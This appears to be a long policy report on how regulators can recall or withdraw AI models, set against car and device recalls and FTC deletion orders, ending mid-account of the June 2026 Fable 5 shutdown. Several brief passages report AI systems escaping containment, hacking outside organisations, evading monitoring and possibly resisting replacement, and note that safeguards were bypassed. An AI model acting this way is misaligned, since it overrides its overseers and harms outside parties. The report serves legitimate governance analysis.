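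Other critics think the company already treats its models too much like people. In a headline about the newsletter, The Decoder wrote that Anthropic "can't stop humanizing its AI models". The newsletter is easy to criticize on these grounds, but someone who is certain that models feel nothing could still want to preserve their weights, either for research or to avoid giving a capable model a reason to resist replacement.

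### What happens to the stored weights

A company can put a retired model back into service if it has preserved the weights and has the machines and software needed for a rollback. Anthropic did something similar when it kept Opus 3 available after officially retiring it. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, which implies that it also keeps at least some retired models in working order.

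Preserving an old model's weights is useful if its replacement turns out to be worse, or if investigators need to reproduce what the old model did. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is voluntary. Any legal duty to do so is a separate matter that comes up in proposals before the US Congress.

Retiring a model removes only part of the risk if the company keeps the weights. The public can no longer misuse the model through the company's products, but a thief who copied the weights could still run it. Each retired model also adds to the weights the company must protect, and the company may be tempted to guard old models less carefully than its current product.

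For now, a thief would probably rather have the newest model, so the old files may add little to the overall risk. A company can also keep them encrypted and disconnected from the systems that answer users' requests, which leaves them less exposed than a model in service. It must protect the files for as long as it keeps them, which under Anthropic's promise means at least as long as Anthropic exists.

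## What do recalls of cars and medical devices, and orders to delete models, show?

A company that controls the software in its vehicles can update a whole fleet within days, but the update may not fix the fault. Other recalls depend on owners to respond, and many don't. US regulators have also required a few companies to delete models, but only specialised ones, and mostly through settlements.

### How a US vehicle recall works

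The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, does not approve vehicles before makers build them. It may order or encourage a recall afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves, often while NHTSA is investigating.

A recall starts with evidence of a safety defect, such as crash reports, owners' complaints or the maker's own monitoring. NHTSA can also act on news reports. It opened an investigation of the robotaxi company Waymo in response to "Media Reports", according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

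A vehicle maker must report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that it exists. The report gives the number of vehicles, the estimated share with the defect, the safety risk, a chronology and the remedy. The maker must then write to the owners, normally within 60 days, and can find their addresses in state registration records. It must repair the vehicle for free, replace it or refund the price, though the right to a free remedy ends 15 years after the first sale.

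The maker also sends NHTSA quarterly progress reports. According to NHTSA, these cover vehicles the maker has repaired, vehicles that needed no repair on inspection, vehicles that were exported, stolen or scrapped, and owners it could not reach.

### How many recalled products get fixed?

NHTSA told Congress that 60% of the vehicles recalled by major makers of cars and light trucks between 2014 and 2018 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites 69% for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018. So roughly a third of recalled vehicles stay unrepaired for a year or more, even though the law requires owners to be notified and the repair is free.

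Older vehicles have much lower recall completion rates. An old industry estimate from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation was 83% for newer vehicles and 44% for those five to ten years old. Older cars have often changed hands, and their owners may no longer visit a dealer. Manufacturers report these rates themselves, and the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, has criticised NHTSA for not verifying them. NHTSA (2025) describes a statistical model that the agency uses to identify high-risk recalls with low completion rates.

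Recalls of other consumer products do far worse than car recalls. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission told a workshop in 2017 that recalls had corrected about 65% of affected products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Most of the corrected products had never left warehouses and shops. The 6% figure probably understates how many people stopped using the product, because someone who throws away a cheap faulty toaster rarely tells the maker. Still, it shows how much registration records help car recalls, since a toaster company usually doesn't know who owns its toasters.

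### What software updates change

Carmakers can fix some faults in connected cars by sending new software over the internet, so owners don't have to visit a dealer. If a software fault creates an unreasonable safety risk, the maker still has to report it and call the fix a recall, as it would for a repair at a dealer.

Tesla used this method in December 2023 for more than two million cars in the US, adding warnings and checks to its Autopilot driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy the following April, after updated cars had further crashes. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so sending the update did not ensure that this part took effect or stayed in effect.

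Robotaxi companies have more control because they own their cars. They can keep the cars off certain roads, or off all roads, while engineers work on a fix.

### Cruise in 2023

Completing a software fix may not be enough to restore a service, as the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

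California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging, a claim Cruise disputed. Two days later Cruise paused driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles so they would stay still after a similar crash.

The recall addressed the driving fault, but it could not restore the permits or the regulator's trust. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless rides had resumed. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) cites the crash as an example of how quickly a safety incident can derail a business in this industry.

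### Waymo's five recalls in a year

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, reported five recalls of its driving software between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Date of report | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a stopped school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | Software update, complete before the report |
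| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy still in development at the time of the report |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update, complete by 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering and continuing along closed freeway lanes | No freeway rides; final remedy still in development on 30 November |
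| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for hand signals from police | Software update, complete by 6 November |

The first three counts come from reports Waymo filed with NHTSA: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the November figure, which seems to cover Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

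According to the school-bus filing, Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With that release, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September.

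Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Every affected car had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The recall began only after that. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents recorded by the Austin school district and whether it had developed a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The next day NHTSA sent a formal demand for information (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

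For Waymo, then, the recall was mostly a public record of a repair it had already made. The record still has some value because it lists the affected software releases, the cause and the dates. Without it, outsiders would have had to take Waymo's word that it had dealt with the problem.

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where they might encounter flooding on higher-speed roads. NHTSA accepted this restriction as an interim remedy but required an amended report describing the final one. It also reminded Waymo to submit a draft of the letter to owners, although Waymo itself owned all the cars.

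### Did the updates work?

Waymo completed the school-bus update on 100% of the affected cars, a far higher rate than any ordinary car recall achieves, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, is examining two incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 cars to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update.

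The incidents after the update show that the problem remained, either because the update failed or because the cars had another fault with the same result. They don't prove that the update made no difference. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA was looking back over almost a year after it, so even a fix that prevented most incidents could leave more after it than before. A rate per mile, or per encounter with a school bus, would be much more informative.

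The freeway problem followed a similar course. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. Its updated software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow down inside them.

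Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that freeway rides gradually returned in late July, so the earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers. The cars were soon entering closed lanes again, and Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

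On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on 5 November and another that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

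Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The other November recall came after a collision. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

In a federal recall, the maker designs the remedy and decides when it is ready, although NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Under the California DMV's ban, Waymo has to show regulators that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to the freeway. The DMV's approach seems safer when a fault has already recurred, because a company under pressure to restore a popular service will probably be more optimistic about its own fix than a regulator.

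The ban was also narrow, and Waymo kept operating on other streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. Shutting the whole service might have made roads more dangerous, because Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. The same caution applies to most AI systems that companies update often.

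### When the FDA can order a recall

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also leaves most recalls of medical devices to the maker. A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally tell the FDA within ten working days. A software patch installed in a hospital can count as a recall, because a recall doesn't require anything to be sent back.

The FDA can order a recall of a medical device that has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing, and after that the FDA may extend the order to a recall. The FDA rarely needs this power, because companies usually act voluntarily once it raises a serious concern.

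Congress doesn't let the FDA order a company to take a device back from individual patients, although the FDA must arrange for them to receive a warning. The EU AI Act's definition of recall similarly leaves out private users. The FDA also can't order a recall from hospitals if taking the device away would be riskier than leaving it. Withdrawing a general-purpose model built into hospital software could also be riskier than leaving it in place.

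### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Recalls of AI-enabled devices are uncommon but tend to come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them, or about 6%, had a total of 182 recall events. This is an average of three each, so recalled devices often had further problems after the first recall.

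About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function. Most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), had a similar result. Among the 903 devices it analysed, those with no information on supporting clinical studies had a higher chance of recall. The estimated hazard of recall (the chance at any given time) was also about 3.3 times as high for devices with incorrect use problems, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing.

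Neither study shows that a clinical trial would have prevented the recalls. Devices that skip trials may differ in other ways, such as what they do or how many hospitals buy them, and heavy use gives people more chances to notice a fault. The low overall rate is also hard to interpret, because devices can have undiscovered faults. Still, the early recalls suggest that ordinary use exposes problems that testing before release missed, as it did with GPT-4o.

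### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further than a recall by requiring companies to delete models. Lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", by analogy with disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up illegal profits. The idea is that a company shouldn't keep a model it built with data it had no right to use, even if it deletes the data.

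The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had gone bankrupt and did not answer the complaint. Three later settlements show how the remedy developed.

In 2021, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, settled FTC allegations that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had also used images from the app to develop facial recognition technology for business customers. The order required it to delete the photos of former users, the facial data it had extracted without clear consent, and any model developed wholly or partly from that material. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said its newest model did not use Ever users' data, so it may have lost little more than an outdated product.

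WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that the company had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled with the FTC in December 2023 over its use of facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same, which extended the remedy beyond its own computers but relied on those companies to comply.

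The FTC relies heavily on companies' own word that they have complied. Everalbum had to send it a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the models. Such a statement gives executives a good reason to be careful, and the FTC can demand records later and seek penalties for a breach. But the statement can't show that no copy exists, and an outsider can't easily tell whether someone copied the files before deleting them or whether a new model contains parts of the old one.

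The FTC was still using this remedy in January 2025, when it finalised an order requiring the location-data broker Gravy Analytics to delete historical location data and products developed from it. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, and in December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The Rytr order had not required deletion, but the decision suggests that the present FTC would hesitate to order the deletion of a valuable model. The Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid cases offer little guidance on how courts would treat a company that fought a deletion order, because those companies agreed to the terms.

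Deletion would be much harsher for a general-purpose model. A company that trained a small facial recognition model on one unlawful set of photos could train another at modest cost. A large language model is trained on a vast range of sources, so a rule covering anything developed "in part" from unlawful data could require deleting the whole model because of a tiny share of its training material. Italy's data protection authority faced a similar choice with ChatGPT in 2023 and let the service return without retraining.

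### What carries over to general-purpose models

A hosted model is more like a Waymo car than a family car, because the provider can act on a recall without waiting for users to do anything. The provider can use its customer accounts as an owner list for sending warnings, which matter most to businesses that need time to test a replacement. People who use the model through another company's product may not be on that list, so that company would have to pass on the warning.

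An open-weight model is closer to the toaster, since the developer usually can't tell who has it. But a toaster maker knows how many toasters it made, while people can copy a weights file any number of times. This makes the model harder to recall in one respect, because nobody can calculate a completion rate without knowing the total.

Defect reports would transfer fairly easily to AI models. A provider could state which versions have the fault, when it first appeared, what caused it and what limits apply until it is fixed, much as Waymo did for its school bus fault. OpenAI voluntarily published much of this information about GPT-4o. Regulators' powers to demand such reports for general-purpose models are a separate matter.

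A defect is harder to define in a general-purpose AI model than in a car. Traffic law requires a car to stop for a school bus, so even a few failures to stop are clearly defects. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no comparable set of rules, and almost any model will occasionally give harmful advice. A regulator would need to decide which failures matter and how often they must occur to justify a recall.

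The remedy also needs a clearer definition than "update the model", because a provider can correct a deployment in several ways. Installing a fix on a hosted model would be easier than making sure it works. Waymo updated every car and still had to recall its freeway software again within months, so a regulator would learn more from testing repeatedly for the original fault than from a report that the update was complete.

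## What powers to withdraw general-purpose models do regulators have today?

The European Commission has the clearest power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU, and to fine a provider that refuses. South Korea can order a company to stop breaking its AI law, which might in some cases mean suspending a model. Neither California's and New York's laws on advanced models nor the US federal government's voluntary schemes include such a power.

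### The EU's route to a recall

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only work with providers informally. Its AI Office can now enforce those duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. Until then, the Commission may struggle to prove a breach involving one of these older models.

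Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers as a sequence that becomes more severe.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What the provider faces |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Ask for documents and other information | A fine for not answering, or for a misleading answer |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do it | A fine for refusing access |
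| Structured dialogue (Articles 92 and 93) | Discuss the problem and possible remedies | A chance to offer commitments |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | Make the provider's offer legally binding and close the matter | A reopened case if it breaks them |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine for not complying |

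The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the final procedural rules, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, presumably so that the provider can't learn the tests.

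The AI Office may not have enough people to use this access often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommends that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The structured dialogue is optional, so the Commission could go straight to a request. But a provider in serious trouble will probably want the dialogue, because it could keep the model on the market. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can accept and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases that end in commitments without a formal finding of infringement.

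The Commission can reopen a case closed this way if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This matters because a completed fix doesn't always end the problem, as with Waymo's school-bus recall.

### Is a "request" an order?

A request under Article 93 works much like an order, because refusing it can be expensive. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". The limit is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. (Christoph also gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the official text sets the same limit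 for all of these failures.)

Still, the Commission can't switch the model off itself. Article 101 allows fines but not penalties that accumulate daily, so a rich company that valued its model highly enough could in theory pay the fine and keep the model available, at least until the Commission fined it again.

Fining a provider also takes time. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can review every Commission decision under the Act and has "unlimited jurisdiction" over penalties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The rules set no deadline for carrying out a recall, so the Commission would have to include one in its request.

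Under Article 93, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". To request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, it has to meet only the general condition that the request is "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission needs more evidence to ask for a better safety filter than to ask for a recall. A court probably wouldn't accept that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a recall request with no evaluation behind it would be easy to challenge.

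### Emergency measures

The procedural rules add a faster power that does take the form of an order. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can impose interim measures "by decision", including to keep a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It can act before opening formal proceedings and needs only a prima facie finding (that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act.

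This power may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the rules under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Taking a model off the market is neither an evaluation nor a fine, and an implementing regulation is supposed to carry out a law without adding to it. By contrast, legislators wrote the Commission's power to order interim measures into the Digital Services Act itself.

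The penalty for ignoring an interim measure is unclear too. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but it doesn't mention interim measures under the procedural rules. The Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach. Most large providers would probably obey first and sue afterwards, so the power could be useful in an emergency even if a court later struck it down.

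Interim measures also require a suspected breach. If a provider had met all its duties but its model still proved dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

### What a recall would involve

The Act doesn't define "recall" for models, so the Commission would need to specify what the provider must do. For a hosted model, the provider would have to cut off EU users of its own apps and API. It would also have to get cloud companies that run the model to do the same, relying on its contracts with them because the Commission's request would go only to the provider.

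Even then, people in the EU might still reach the model through a foreign product that uses it, as Italians reached GPT-3.5 through PizzaGPT in 2023. The model would also stay online outside the EU unless the provider chose to withdraw it everywhere. Article 93 does not require the provider to delete the weights.

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, though providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. A representative gives the Commission a contact, but not necessarily any assets to seize if the provider ignores a fine. A company with offices and large customers in Europe has much more to lose than one like DeepSeek.

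A model released for free can still be subject to a recall request. The European Commission's definition of making a model available covers supply "in return for payment or free of charge", if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. This includes open weights that a company publishes as part of its business, but might not include a model uploaded by a hobbyist.

The request would do little about copies that people had already downloaded, and most forks would have no provider of their own for the Commission to ask. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few people who fine-tune a large model come close to that.

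### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has taken only the first step, requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

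Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can usually decline a "simple" request without penalty, but it can be fined for giving misleading answers. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines for failing to comply.

The first round of letters looks more like a survey than an investigation. The letters went mainly to companies that weren't already talking informally with the AI Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

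The Commission then turned to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

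*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also wanted to know about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

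By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation, no Article 93 request and no fine against a model provider. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission goes further if necessary, up to removing models from the market.

A fine could take a long time, judging by cases under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against the social network X, within months of gaining its powers. Christoph points out that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, and X was not fined until December 2025, two years after its case opened. The Commission can ask for a recall without waiting for a fine, but it would probably want to gather similarly thorough evidence first.

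It is also unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that this exempts the companies' testing. The Commission might reply that a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks includes testing its models safely.

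A regulator dealing with an unreleased model would need the power to stop or contain a test inside the company, which Article 93 doesn't clearly provide. Withdrawal would be the wrong remedy because the model has no public users to cut off.

### National authorities and dangerous AI systems

National authorities in the EU can act more directly, but only against AI systems, not the models inside them. Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, an authority that suspects that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority requires the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days.

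If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans. If nobody objects, the measure stands and the other member states must take similar action. The Commission has no equivalent procedure for a model whose provider refuses an Article 93 request.

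National authorities can currently act on fewer kinds of breach than legislators originally planned, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028. The Act's bans, including the one on social scoring, already apply.

An Article 79 order also leaves the underlying model available. If a German authority forced a hiring tool off the market, the tool's developer could presumably keep using the same model in other products.

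The AI Office may be able to use this procedure against products such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the system around it. Article 75 gives the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority over such systems. Before the Digital Omnibus passed, Christoph reported that it would make the Office the only supervisor of these systems. In principle, the Commission could therefore take ChatGPT off the EU market without settling what it means to recall a model. OpenAI's business customers would keep their access through the API, so withdrawing ChatGPT would address a fault in the app much better than a dangerous capability in the model.

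### Suspension powers in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the science ministry order a company to stop or correct a violation. The ministry can use this power to enforce the Act's safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those duties include identifying and reducing risks throughout the model's life.

The order applies to the violation rather than the model, so a company that had skipped its risk assessment could comply by carrying one out and keep the model online. The ministry might argue that some violations can only be stopped by taking the model offline, but the Act doesn't mention withdrawal or recall of a model. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a large AI company, and the government has promised to hold off on fines for at least the first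 year.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect in March 2026, explicitly lets the authorities require a company to suspend, recall or reassess an AI system after a serious incident. Like Article 79 in the EU, this power covers systems, so an authority that wanted to stop a model would probably have to act against each product that used it. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it has no penalties.

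The UK relies mainly on laws that weren't written for AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers and has no power to order a withdrawal. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, and in October 2023 it warned Snap that it might issue such an order over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. Snap carried out a fuller risk assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 with the chatbot still running.

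In the most serious cases, Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. The Act covers some chatbots, such as those built into social networks. If one of these services were blocked, other companies could still offer the same model.

China's filing rules, discussed earlier, also act on services offered to the public.

### The United States

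None of the US measures aimed specifically at advanced models lets a regulator withdraw one. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a review of such models, but it is voluntary, so it can't force a company to take a model down. Ten days later, when the government wanted two of Anthropic's models offline, it used export controls.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might persuade a company to withdraw a model, but the companies' promises can't give the government the legal power to order a withdrawal.

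California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is mostly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives state officials no power to make a company switch off a model, even if they learn that it is dangerous.

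The California law could lead to a withdrawal indirectly, because it also allows penalties for developers that break their own frameworks. If a company had promised in its framework to take a model offline under certain conditions, keeping it online under those conditions could be a violation. But the company writes the framework, so it can make the conditions vague or leave the promise out.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down the models it covered, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

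In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

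States can still sue under ordinary consumer protection law, as eight attorneys general did against OpenAI in October 2026. A judge could order a company to change a product or stop offering it, but the state would first have to prove its claims, or at least convince the judge that the harm was too urgent to wait for a trial.

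## How did a US order take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Some US organisations got approval to use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

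### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations use such models for defensive security work.

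Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

The US government was already uneasy about Anthropic. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute over who could use the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.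 Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Soon after the release, Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred Jassy to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

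At least five companies besides Amazon warned senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date (US Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the flaw |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to act |
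| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

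Accounts of the morning of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw the model's export as a security threat. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection.

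### Why a ban on foreign nationals reached everyone

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. A provider can block a whole country fairly easily by checking where users connect from, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. But a user's location doesn't reveal their citizenship. A French student in Boston connects from an American IP address, and a US company's account may serve staff of many nationalities.

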